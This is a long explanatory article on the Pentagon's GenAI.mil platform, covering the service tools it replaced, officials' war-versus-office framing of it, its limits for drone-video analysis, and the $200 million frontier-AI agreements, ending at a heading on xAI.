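# GenAI.mil: how the Pentagon gave three million people access to Google Gemini

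## What GenAI.mil is and what it replaced

GenAI.mil is a website where people who work for the US Department of Defense can use commercial artificial intelligence (AI) from their office computers. The department opened it on 9 December 2025 with one product, Gemini for Government, Google Cloud's version of its Gemini AI for public agencies. In its launch release, the War Department (2025), as the administration has also called the Department of Defense since September 2025, promised access to civilians, contractors and military personnel. It credited the work to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit in its Office of Research and Engineering. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs that office, put the number of people covered at three million, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). Google Cloud (2025)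 announced the same day that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had selected Gemini. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out GenAI platform to all personnel, using Google's Gemini* (2025) noted that Michael had recently taken over the CDAO too, which had been independent until then.

### What a user sees

To open the site, users need a common access card (the department's standard identity card) and a connection to its unclassified network. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) describes a page with a green banner across the top listing what users may and may not share, a reminder to double-check the tool's output, and a chat window below. Users can upload files and ask questions about them, draw on web search results, run a "deep research" function that gathers material for a longer write-up, and return to earlier conversations, according to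 CDO Magazine's *US Marine Corps Adopts GenAI.mil as Official Enterprise AI Platform* (2026). Google Cloud's examples at launch were routine office tasks: summarizing a policy handbook, drawing up a compliance checklist for a project, and pulling the key terms out of a statement of work. In 2026 the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

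The chat window gives users access to a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and writes answers to written requests, called prompts. According to the CDAO's glossary of AI terms, the training text can reach several terabytes. The model composes each answer from patterns it has learned, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Readers can easily miss these errors because, as the CDAO's definition stresses, they sound plausible. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up passages in chosen documents and then writes its answer from them, is a partial remedy. An officer who uploads a regulation and asks what it requires is relying on this method.

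The department keeps classified and unclassified work on separate networks. NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries everyday business, and SIPRNet (the S stands for "Secret") carries classified material. GenAI.mil runs only on NIPRNet. Much of what passes over NIPRNet is still sensitive, and the government labels a large part of it controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires officials to protect. The Pentagon cleared GenAI.mil for CUI at Impact Level 5, its cloud security level for the more sensitive unclassified data. Ordinary public chatbots have no such clearance, so an employee who pastes a controlled document into one has leaked it.

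### Task Force Lima and the cell that followed it

The department had been working on generative AI for more than two years before the launch. In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO. Its founding memo, *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force*, directed it to guide the department's use of the technology and make recommendations to the bodies that set policy. The task force collected possible uses from across the department and sorted them into 15 areas, according to remarks by Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, that DefenseScoop published. The CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists eight areas related to warfighting, including operational planning, intelligence and cyber operations, and seven related to running the institution, including finance, personnel, procurement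 and legal work.

The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists hallucinations, security weaknesses and underdeveloped testing methods as limits on where commanders should use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. It also reports that even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power, and that procurement rules written for hardware were slowing everyone down.

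The summary recommended relying on commercial products and spending the department's own research money only where those fell short of military needs. It also recommended expanding two tools that the services already ran, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so that curious employees would have something safer than public chatbots. These recommendations are consistent if the government-run tools were a stopgap until cleared commercial products arrived. Its other recommendations included experiments and pilot projects to give the department a deeper understanding of the technology before any enterprise-wide deployment. A year later, the Pentagon deployed the technology across the entire enterprise. Whether it had learned enough by then depends largely on how much weight one gives to the services' own trials.

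The CDAO closed Task Force Lima in December 2024 and set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office for bringing in commercial technology. Jon Elliott, the cell's deputy director, called it the "natural evolution" of the task force in an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. Lima had explored the field, and the cell was meant to put tools into use. It was assigned to run pilots in the areas Lima had identified and to deliver "frontier" models, the most capable ones that the leading companies sell. By the time GenAI.mil launched, the cell and the CDAO had moved under Michael.

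### The tools the services already had

The military services built their own tools while the task force was doing its study. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot developed by its information directorate in Rome, New York, on an in-house software platform called Dark Saber. The laboratory presented it as an "experimental bridge" that would let staff learn by doing while commercial products went through security review. It was free for users and their units, and it helped with correspondence, background papers and computer code. More than 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the department had used it by the end, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. That is nearly a quarter of the workforce that GenAI.mil set out to reach, which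 is hard to reconcile with Michael's remark at the launch that the department had "very little to show" for five years of AI. However, the 700,000 figure counts everyone who ever used the tool and gives little indication of how many kept using it.

The Army's counterpart was CamoGPT. According to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*, the Army began developing it in the fall of 2023, first deployed it in the spring of 2024, and had 75,000 users by August 2025. Three service members and five contractors at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center ran it. They hosted models that companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral had published for anyone to use, rather than training their own. Aidan Doyle, an engineer on the team, wanted to develop a model specific to the Army, which he expected to be better with Army acronyms and doctrine.

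The Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024) told Marines they could use either CamoGPT or NIPRGPT, and its lists of features show how much the two tools overlapped. Both kept chat histories, accepted PDF, Word and text files, retrieved passages from documents, sorted conversations into folders and offered preset prompts for routine jobs. The message suggests CamoGPT for award write-ups and weekly situation reports, and NIPRGPT for complicated emails and policy drafts, but the listed features don't explain this division. The important difference was that CamoGPT, unlike NIPRGPT, also ran on SIPRNet. Places on NIPRGPT were limited, so Marines who applied might be put on a waiting list.

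A third approach was to buy a product from Ask Sage, a company founded by Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer. The product uses models from several AI companies to check one another's answers, and conventional software makes further checks, Chaillan told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion*, 2025). Models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks, but using several companies' models means the customer doesn't depend on one supplier. The Army began with 400 accounts, AFCEA reported, and in May 2025 opened the product to the whole service as the Army Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace.

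Users could try the Workspace free for 30 days, after which their organizations had to obtain tokens, units of prepaid use, under a five-year contract with a ceiling of $49 million, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). The Army used the Workspace to write that announcement. The main example in it was the revision of 300,000 personnel descriptions in one week, which the Army estimated would have taken 50,000 hours by hand, at ten minutes each. The announcement gives no error rate for the revised descriptions and does not count the time needed to check them. About 19,000 people signed up in the first 45 days, though Breaking Defense noted that the free trial may account for some of that. In June the CDAO paid Ask Sage another $10 million to extend the service for a year to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of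 Defense. In July the CDAO (2025) explained that staff elsewhere in the department could use generative models inside existing data systems such as Advana and Maven Smart System.

### Why officials called it fragmented

By mid-2025, access to AI depended on which service a person belonged to, which network they used and whether their office had bought tokens. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) called the services' policies and approaches "fragmented" and attributed this to disputes over who owned the data and difficulties in buying the tools.

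The sharpest disagreement was between the Army and the Air Force. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told Breaking Defense in *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that the tool had been "great for training" but that he was not comfortable with its security, particularly for personal information and sensitive contract data. Yet the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), cleared for release that July, said that NIPRGPT held an authority to operate, the formal approval a military system needs before it can be used. The two services had reached opposite conclusions about using the same tool for the same kind of data, so a soldier and an airman drafting a paper together could not count on having the same software.

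Before GenAI.mil, Marines used AI tools that belonged to other services and that the Corps itself described as experimental. Capt. Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* that there had been "no enterprise solution" for Marines, meaning no tool intended for all of them, until GenAI.mil arrived.

### One platform or several

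The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, urged the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively and called for federal employees to have access to frontier language models and training in their use, as Mondaq's *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* summarizes it. The War Department's launch release presents GenAI.mil as delivering on that plan. The call for access and training left open whether the Pentagon should expand the tools the services already had or give everyone one commercial platform.

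Garciga had argued for fewer tools since before GenAI.mil existed. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying he did not want "a bazillion flowers blooming", because that gets expensive quickly and makes data hard to protect. Each tool needs its own security review and has to satisfy the rules on federal records and freedom of information, which, he pointed out, still apply when an AI writes the document. He was also scornful of government teams that rebuilt what companies already sold: "Everybody was doing a science project." Some AI companies, which had a commercial interest in the matter, had made the same complaint about NIPRGPT. (An Air Force spokesperson described NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated, so the distinction between building and buying was never very clear.) The other argument is that a site open to anyone with an access card, with no waiting list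 and no tokens to buy, reaches the clerk or corporal who would otherwise have used a public chatbot.

The case for several tools came mostly from people who had worked with them. A defense official who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop in December 2025 valued the older systems because users could choose the documents the model drew on, so a unit's answers came from sources it trusted. The same official complained that GenAI.mil offered less than NIPRGPT had. Another official, familiar with the department's earlier language models, feared that the Pentagon was locking itself into separate commercial products. Both may have been attached to systems they had built or run, and they spoke barely a week after launch. Still, in a memo from the same month, the Air Force conceded that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative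 AI platform by Dec. 31*.

Garciga's argument supports buying commercial AI more firmly than it supports GenAI.mil in particular. The Army Workspace was already commercial, cleared for CUI and in use at joint headquarters. It also offered models from several companies, while GenAI.mil launched with models from only one. But it had no way to serve three million people without charging their offices for use. The Pentagon could have paid to extend it further, as the CDAO had begun to do in June, but chose a new platform with room for more suppliers later.

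Some services dropped their own tools for GenAI.mil, and others kept them. The Air Force shut NIPRGPT at the end of December 2025, and in January the Marine Corps moved its general-purpose AI use onto GenAI.mil to end what its *MARADMIN 018/26* (2026) calls "duplicative" tools. The Army kept both of its tools. CamoGPT went back to being a research project, and the Workspace, which by then had more than 23 models, stayed open across the service, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026). The Coast Guard adopted GenAI.mil but also kept refining its own system, Ask Hamilton. GenAI.mil did not yet have a replacement for CamoGPT on the classified networks. Michael wanted to bring generative AI to those networks too, but he meant to start with the three million people on the unclassified side.

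## Deciding what it was for: the "digital battlefield" and office work

On launch day, Pete Hegseth, his department's press office and Google described the same website in very different terms. Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said in a video on X that "the future of American warfare is here, and it's spelled AI". He said that GenAI.mil put the most powerful AI models "directly into the hands of every American warrior", according to Fox Business' *Pentagon launches military AI platform powered by Google Gemini for defense operations*. He said they could use the models to conduct deep research, format documents and "even analyze video or imagery at unprecedented ...".

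Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) correctly attributes the phrase "digital battlefield" to the department's press release, not to Hegseth. In the release, the War Department promised an "AI-driven culture change" that would "dominate the digital battlefield for years to come". Michael called AI "America's next Manifest Destiny", after the nineteenth-century belief that the country was bound to expand across the continent. The listed functions were more modest: conversation in plain English, answers drawn from documents, and web search.

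Google Cloud wrote about "unclassified business processes", offering help with summarizing handbooks, drawing up checklists, bringing in new employees, repetitive administration and contracting. Only one item on its list, "detailed risk assessments for operational planning", sounded military. Hegseth's memo to staff was closer to Google's list than to his video. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that he recommended the tool for writing documents and doing research. His recommendation left out video and imagery.

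The day before the launch, Michael told reporters that the department would use AI in three ways, according to *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025). "Enterprise" use meant making employees more productive, as any large organization would want to. Intelligence use meant working through material, such as satellite data, that the department collects but never fully analyzes. Warfighting use meant "logistics, planning, modeling and simulation". He was talking about AI on networks "at different classification levels", and GenAI.mil would cover only the lowest. At the launch, however, he said "we're launching that for three primary use cases", as DefenseScoop reported. A listener could easily have concluded that the new website would serve all three, although he said in the same speech that the higher classification levels would come later.

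The three categories became the pillars of the War Department's January 2026 AI strategy, which listed GenAI.mil separately from the department's projects for managing battles and handling intelligence. In May 2026 Michael told a special operations convention that warfighting was the most important of the three, according to the department's *Senior DOW Tech Official Says Department AI Use Up 1,775%* (2026).

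None of this made clear what had changed on an employee's own computer. When Axios published *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025), the department had not answered a question about what new capabilities its staff had. Google replied to Axios with a link to the department's press release.

### An analyst with a drone clip

Video analysis was the most military of the tasks Hegseth named, but he didn't say what kind of video he meant. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot who had also trained drone units, retold the claim as "analyzing drone footage" in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026). That is a natural interpretation, since the defense secretary had just been talking about warfare. Suppose an analyst has ten minutes of drone video and wants to know how many trucks passed a crossroads.

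Whether GenAI.mil can help depends first on which network holds the clip. If the footage is secret, it belongs on SIPRNet, where the analyst can't open GenAI.mil. Copying it to an unclassified computer to upload it would be a security breach. Top secret footage is even more restricted. Michael later said that secret and top secret work needs an "air-gapped" cloud, one with no connection to other systems, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*.

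Military video can fall at any of these levels. A week after the launch, Hegseth refused to release what he called the "top secret, full, unedited video" of a September strike on a suspected drug boat, as Fox News' *Pentagon won't release 'top secret, full, unedited video'* (2025) reported. The White House had already published 30 seconds of footage from the same operation, according to Axios' *Public won't see Venezuela second strike video* (2025). Those recordings showed a disputed attack, whereas a routine surveillance clip may carry a lower classification or none. Footage from disaster relief is more likely to be uploaded. For example, the Air National Guard has shown Project Theia software that identifies roads and landmarks in live video to guide people fighting wildfires.

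If the clip is unclassified, or is CUI that GenAI.mil is cleared to handle, the analyst can consider using Gemini to review it. According to Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for software developers, Gemini models can describe a video, divide it into segments, answer questions about it and refer to particular moments by timestamp. The analyst could use the timestamps to jump to each reported truck and check that it is in the video.

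The practical limits are tighter. In the commercial product, users can upload images of up to 30 megabytes and videos of up to 200 megabytes, according to Google Cloud's *Chat with the assistant*. At five megabits a second, a moderate rate for high-definition video, 200 megabytes holds a little over five minutes, so the analyst would have to cut the clip in two or compress it. The Pentagon's version may have different limits, or may not take video at all. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists document uploads among the authorized features but not video analysis. That guidance covers Impact Level 4, however, one step below GenAI.mil's level, so the features authorized on GenAI.mil may differ.

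Gemini also processed video as a series of still frames, taking one per second by default, according to Agentpedia (2026). A truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour covers about 17 meters between frames, so it would probably appear in several of them as it crossed the picture. A muzzle flash, or a man stepping quickly through a doorway, could fall between frames and appear in none. In September 2026 Google introduced a method that lets some newer models select which parts of a video to examine more closely. Google announced this for its commercial developer service, and it isn't known whether GenAI.mil has it.

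The Pentagon already had systems for this work. In 2017 it started Project Maven to train software to find vehicles, people and buildings in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google was an early contractor but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested. In 2025 it dropped its commitment to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance, as Dataconomy's *Google Gemini powers new GenAI.mil platform for US military* (2025) noted. The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It maps detections from drone and satellite imagery alongside other intelligence, and military staffs use it to find and follow possible targets.

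The two products differ most in how data reaches them. Maven draws on imagery and intelligence feeds on the classified networks where analysts already work, and it records where each object is. A GenAI.mil user has to upload a file to a chat window and gets back a written answer. Because staff can also use generative models inside Maven, an analyst with access to Maven gains little by uploading a video to GenAI.mil. The website would be more useful to people who have no reason to use Maven, such as an engineer with a video of a damaged runway or an instructor with a recording of an exercise.

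There is little public evidence that anyone uses GenAI.mil even for that. Sean Rugge and Silas Schaeffer, who worked on training for the Marine Corps, found that it could analyze images, PDFs and spreadsheets, but they did not report testing video. Lopez reported that when someone asked the tool how it would help the department, its answer included "processing and analyzing satellite images". This is poor evidence, since a model's description of itself can be wrong about what its owners have switched on.

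The success stories that officials chose to share with Nextgov for *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) were about office work. A user at Navy Recruiting Command built a personnel and account management database in three months instead of several years. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the time needed to draft statements of work "from weeks to hours", which helped secure $1 million in last-minute funding.

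Google employees discussed imagery in AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored in mid-2026. Joshua Marcuse, director of defense strategy at Google's public sector division, described combining overhead images, maps and intercepted signals "maybe to find a pilot floating in the ocean". His colleague Jonathan Hudgins said in the same article that the uses he was seeing for agents, models set up to carry out repeated tasks, were generally low-risk and administrative. Google had good reason to advertise a real case of image analysis on GenAI.mil, but half a year after the launch it offered a hypothetical one. People may be doing such work without publicity, but on this evidence Hegseth's claim describes what Gemini models can do in general and hasn't been shown to describe what the Pentagon's staff do with them.

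### "The average employee"

By June 2026 Michael was describing the platform much as Google had. In a conversation recorded in the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Dan Patt, a senior fellow at the think tank, asked him about hallucinations and about employees who hand their work to the model. Michael answered that everything had risks, and that the department offered training and had written clear policies. He said that "right now at this level" the department was talking about "the average employee", not warfighters in Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

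His examples fitted that description. People were using the site to write job descriptions and to draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He presented this as catching up with "what's basic in the commercial world".

In the same conversation, Michael gave satellite imagery as an example of a separate project. He said the department has 50 years of it, which analysts have to go through by hand. He wanted software to point out anomalies and make each analyst ten times more effective. This is close to what Hegseth had seemed to promise on launch day, but Michael didn't connect it with GenAI.mil. When Patt turned to warfighting, Michael said that people draw up target lists independently of AI, which could then help them decide when to strike, based on the weather and the position of friendly forces.

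Michael offered reassurance about office use by comparing AI to web browsers. Employees can search for things the department doesn't want them to look at, so it has policies against that, and he thought AI was "not that different". The comparison works for misuse, but it doesn't cover an employee who asks a proper question and gets a false answer, which is what Patt had asked about. A browser takes its user to a page with an author and a date, whereas a model writes something new that the user still has to check.

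Michael's December scheme had already treated office work as a category of its own, so it would be too strong to say he had retreated. But he now said plainly which part of the scheme GenAI.mil belonged to. Hegseth still emphasized combat. AFCEA quotes a speech from around the same time in which he called AI "a lethality multiplier" that would make American forces "faster, deadlier and completely dominant on the battlefield".

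### Whether the martial language helped

Officials talked about office software in terms of war, and Michael's reason for doing so was urgency. GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale* reports that he told reporters China had carried out the largest military build-up in history in the previous 10 to 15 years, and that the war in Ukraine had produced a "robot on robot front line". He thought the Pentagon had not caught up. He compared AI to the first touchscreen phones, which puzzled people looking for a keyboard until they held the phones themselves. By this argument, staff who learn to use AI on memos now will be readier for more serious uses later, and a department that waits for a perfect military application will start late.

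Emelia Probasco, a Navy veteran and former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepted much of this in an interview with Fox News. She called GenAI.mil a "critical first step" in training. It gave people a safe place to find out what the tools were good for, when some had probably been trying similar tools on their home computers against the rules. She also thought China was experimenting quickly with AI in every area of warfare. But she said that using a chatbot to prepare talking points "is not what's going to win the war", and that the systems that might give the United States an advantage were not the kind a department hands to every service member.

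Another argument is that the Pentagon is slow to change and needs a push from the top. Marcuse made it in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), where he credited "decisive, aggressive leadership" with overcoming inertia and silencing doubters. He works for the supplier, and he was praising the whole campaign rather than its vocabulary. Officials explained the platform's rapid growth without mentioning the rhetoric. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov that growth had been "organic" and that the department didn't prescribe how people should use the tools. Michael told his audience at the Hudson Institute that employees already used AI in their private lives but hadn't had it at work. If they are right, the platform might have grown nearly as fast had the department announced it with an emailed link instead of a video about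 the future of warfare.

The language may even have put some people off. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit told DefenseScoop that he had decided not to use GenAI.mil for now, partly because its military purpose was unclear to him. One man's reaction doesn't outweigh more than a million sign-ups, but it runs against the idea that talk of battle motivates reluctant service members to use the tool.

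Hudgins, who is also a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserve, gave a plainer reason for connecting paperwork with war. He estimated that administration takes two to three hours of a service member's working day, and every hour saved could go to preparing a flight or repairing an aircraft. This is a sensible case for GenAI.mil, but it also applies to better payroll software, and it does not by itself support calling GenAI.mil the future of American warfare.

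Critics immediately noticed the mismatch. 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* observed that Hegseth had talked about lethality and then listed research, formatting and video, which it called "office work, basically". Burke expected neither catastrophe nor miracles from the technology. He thought that in "the boring future we live in", it would make good staff better and let lazy ones be lazier.

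Exaggeration at a product launch is common and mostly harmless, but it can mislead users about how far to trust the tool. The department said in its press release that the tools' certification for CUI and Impact Level 5 made them "secure for operational use". Those certifications cover data protection, not the accuracy of Gemini's answers, but an officer who reads "operational use" in an announcement about dominating the battlefield could reasonably take it as permission to rely on the tools in operations. For a risk assessment, one of Google's examples, an officer could enter an unclassified plan for a river-crossing exercise into GenAI.mil without breaking any classification rule. If the model left out a hazard and nobody noticed, soldiers could drown.

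The language also left room for rumor. On launch day, Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* repeated an anonymous source's claim that the new tool would help identify military targets. Nobody has corroborated the claim, and an unclassified website would be a strange place for such work. But the department could have dismissed it more easily if it had introduced the site as a cleared chatbot for documents.

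*A first look at GenAI.mil*, a January 2026 commentary by Rugge and Schaeffer, took the military ambition seriously and judged the product against it. Rugge had overseen an online learning system for more than 250,000 Marines, and Schaeffer had helped manage it as a contractor. They considered the platform's clearance for controlled information its greatest strength. In their tests, it turned a PDF into a PowerPoint presentation and charted performance data for different ranks. They called it a "crucial and secure foundation" but an unfinished product, a few steps behind what companies were selling to the public.

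Their complaints were about ordinary software features, but they described the effects on a military unit. Users had to upload their files again for each query, which would slow an intelligence analyst when "seconds matter". The site couldn't generate images, so an officer preparing a briefing couldn't quickly produce a picture of a target area. It also had no application programming interface (API), the connection through which other programs can send requests to a model, so it couldn't work with mission planning software or logistics trackers. The classification limit would rule out some of these uses even if the site had the missing features, since intelligence reports and target areas are often secret. The improvements the two men asked for, such as stored files, shared workspaces and an API, would help a personnel office just as much.

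By the time Schaeffer returned to the subject in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* in the spring of 2026, GenAI.mil had gained an API and image generation, though both failed often enough to annoy people. Its agents could use only public sources and files that users had uploaded. They had no access to the department's email or shared folders, so an analyst with a drone clip would still have had to upload it manually.

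## Buying the models: the $200 million contracts

Five months before GenAI.mil opened, the CDAO signed an agreement with Google worth up to $200 million. It was one of four such agreements. OpenAI received the first in June 2025, and on 14 July the office announced awards of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The department is known to have committed only about $2 million to Google, and it is doubtful whether any of that paid for the accounts of three million people. Some news reports have nevertheless treated Google's agreement as the purchase of GenAI.mil, which makes $200 million look like the price of the website.

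### What the companies agreed to do

Each company was to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both warfighting and office work, with completion expected in July 2026, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). The CDAO said the prototypes would be "agentic AI workflows" but didn't specify which jobs it had in mind. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* used vacation planning as an example of how agents differ from generative models. A generative model can suggest an itinerary and a hotel, while an agent can also book the room with the traveler's credit card.

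OpenAI was more specific about its own award. It described a pilot program in administration, covering health care for service members and their families, data on weapons programs and purchases, and cyber defense. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies.

In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), who ran Google's federal business, listed three things the department "may deploy": the specialized chips on which Google runs its AI, a product called Agentspace for building and running agents, and all of Google's data centers in the contiguous United States. Kelly didn't describe what the department would use them for, and mentioned neither GenAI.mil nor Gemini for Government, a product Google announced five weeks later.

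The four contracts were "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most of the rules for ordinary federal contracts. Congress allows such agreements for research and prototypes, largely so that the military can buy from companies that would otherwise avoid its paperwork. These four were also "fixed amount" agreements, under which a company receives agreed sums instead of billing for its costs. If the department chose a company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award that company a production contract, which can be much larger, without another competition.

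Outsiders learn less about these deals than about ordinary contracts. HigherGov, a company that republishes federal contract data, lists Google's agreement as competed but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable". Four companies won agreements, but without a list of bidders, a reader can't tell whether any others bid and lost.

### How much of the $200 million is real

The ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. An option gives the government the right, but not the duty, to order more work on terms already settled. An obligation is money the government has legally committed to spend, and a payment is money it has paid out. Breaking Defense reported that the total for the four companies would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option, "which isn't guaranteed".

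When the CDAO signed the agreements, it obligated $1,999,998 to each company, or 1% of the ceiling, all from research funds. HigherGov's entry for Google shows the same amount but describes the agreement as "worth up to $1,999,998", although the ceiling is $200 million. The entry also gives an end date of July 2027, a year later than the official notice. Officials last updated the entry in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened, and may have committed more to Google since.

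By the end of March 2026, nine months after signing its agreement with OpenAI, the department had extended it by a year, to June 2027, and raised the amount by one dollar, according to HigherGov. The Pentagon may have treated Google differently, since Google's product was the first on the website. Neither company's HigherGov entry includes payments.

The $200 million is a limit on spending, and the agreement covers prototypes for warfighting as well as office software, so that figure isn't the price of GenAI.mil. The limit works out to about $67 for each of three million people, and the money actually obligated works out to 67 cents each. Neither per-person figure refers to a particular period, so they can't be compared with an annual software subscription.

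GenAI.mil could also cost more than $67 per person, because the department can pay for the platform from other budgets and through other contracts. According to HigherGov, the Army ordered $3.7 million of Google services for a year in September 2025 through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the department's shared contract for cloud computing. The Pentagon therefore had another way to buy from Google, though nothing connects that order with GenAI.mil. The platform also needs staff to run it, train users and review its security, and their salaries wouldn't appear in any agreement with Google.

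The department has asked Congress to fund GenAI.mil but has not said publicly how much it wants for the platform alone. GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization* quotes the department as including "continued support for the GenAI.mil platform" in a larger request that also covered new AI tools and infrastructure.

### A 47-cent price

The July agreement may not have paid for access to Gemini. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that agencies could buy Gemini for Government for 47 cents "per agency", not per person (GSA, 2025). The offer included search across an organization's documents, a deep research agent and tools for employees to build their own agents. It was valid through 2026, and FedScoop reported that 47 cents bought one year of access.

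GSA's announcement did not mention the Pentagon, but Michael apparently linked the 47-cent deal to the department in an interview on launch day. According to a summary of the interview, TBPN Digest's *Under Secretary Emil Michael* (2025), he presented the deal as a way for Google to win a customer and find out what the department would use, and he expected to pay market rates later. The summary wrongly places the launch on classified networks and wrongly gives the price as 47 cents per user. At that rate the department would have owed about $1.4 million, whereas under GSA's terms it would have owed 47 cents in total, or a few dollars if each military service counted as an agency.

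Other reports link GenAI.mil to the July agreement. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* called it the "fruition" of the $200 million contract. In April 2026, eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* described GenAI.mil as one of the unclassified systems on which the department used Gemini under that contract. Neither article gave a price for access. On launch day, DefenseScoop called details of the implementation "sparse" and mentioned the four agreements without linking GenAI.mil to any of them.

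These accounts are compatible if the Pentagon took the licenses at GSA's price and used the July agreement for the engineering. GSA's product had a civilian security authorization, and it needed extra work to meet the department's Impact Level 5 requirement. Google may also have absorbed the cost of that work to win the customer. The Pentagon hasn't published the order or the invoice, which would settle the question. It most likely paid next to nothing for the first year of access, but this conclusion depends heavily on one unofficial summary of an interview.

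GSA's statistics slightly support this reading. In September 2026, GSA said its AI agreements had extended access to "roughly 3.5 million federal employees". The federal government has fewer civilian employees than that, so GSA was probably counting military personnel too. It could also have counted some people twice, since many agencies took more than one company's product.

Khalsa (2026), writing for a company that resells Google's products, reported in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* that agencies had until 30 September to buy twelve months of Gemini for Government at the first-year price of 47 cents. If the Pentagon's twelve months began at the launch, they would end in December 2026. What it will pay after that isn't public. OpenAI has already changed its government-wide offer to charge by use. From October 2026, agencies pay half the usual rate per token, with no minimum order.

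If Google charged a hypothetical $10 a month per person, three million accounts would cost $360 million a year, more than the entire ceiling of the July agreement. Charging by use would cost less if most people rarely logged in, but it would bring back the budgeting problem that the Army Workspace had with its prepaid tokens.

Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, defended the cheap introductory offers by saying that agencies had wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". A trial is reasonable when nobody can know a product's value in advance, but one that covers an entire workforce is hard to end. After a year, employees have saved prompts and built agents, and some of the military services have shut down the tools they might have gone back to. The department would then be negotiating with a supplier it could not easily drop, unless it had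 others ready.

### One supplier or four

The best practical argument for signing with four companies is that if Google raises its price or falls behind, the department can send work to a competitor whose models it has already tried. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Michael compared the plan to ordinary business practice, in which a company might use Claude, Anthropic's model, for writing software and Gemini for other things. He wanted all four companies' models available at every classification level. The department later added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, but not Claude.

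Managing four suppliers costs more, which was Garciga's complaint about running many tools. Having four also gives the Pentagon little bargaining power if employees' files and agents work with only one supplier's tools. On launch day the Pentagon had agreements with four companies, but GenAI.mil offered only Google's model. Google Cloud attributed its selection to capabilities that matched the department's "mandate for speed and security", in particular its Impact Level 5 authorization. That explains why Google could go first, but it doesn't show how Gemini compared with the other models on the work employees would give it.

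The CDAO bought commercial models instead of building its own, a policy it called "commercial-first". The department would have struggled to afford to build the most capable models. According to Breaking Defense, OpenAI was earning $10 billion a year by mid-2025 and had raised $40 billion from investors that March. The entire $800 million would have been 8% of that annual revenue, far too little to build a competing model.

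The realistic alternative was for the government to host published models itself, as the Army had done with CamoGPT. A government team that does this can keep a model unchanged for as long as it likes, and no supplier can raise the price or object to a use. But the team has to do its own maintenance and usually works with less capable models. The Pentagon didn't publish a comparison of the two approaches on ordinary staff work. A somewhat weaker model might have been good enough for drafting memos and summarizing regulations.

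### The questions about xAI

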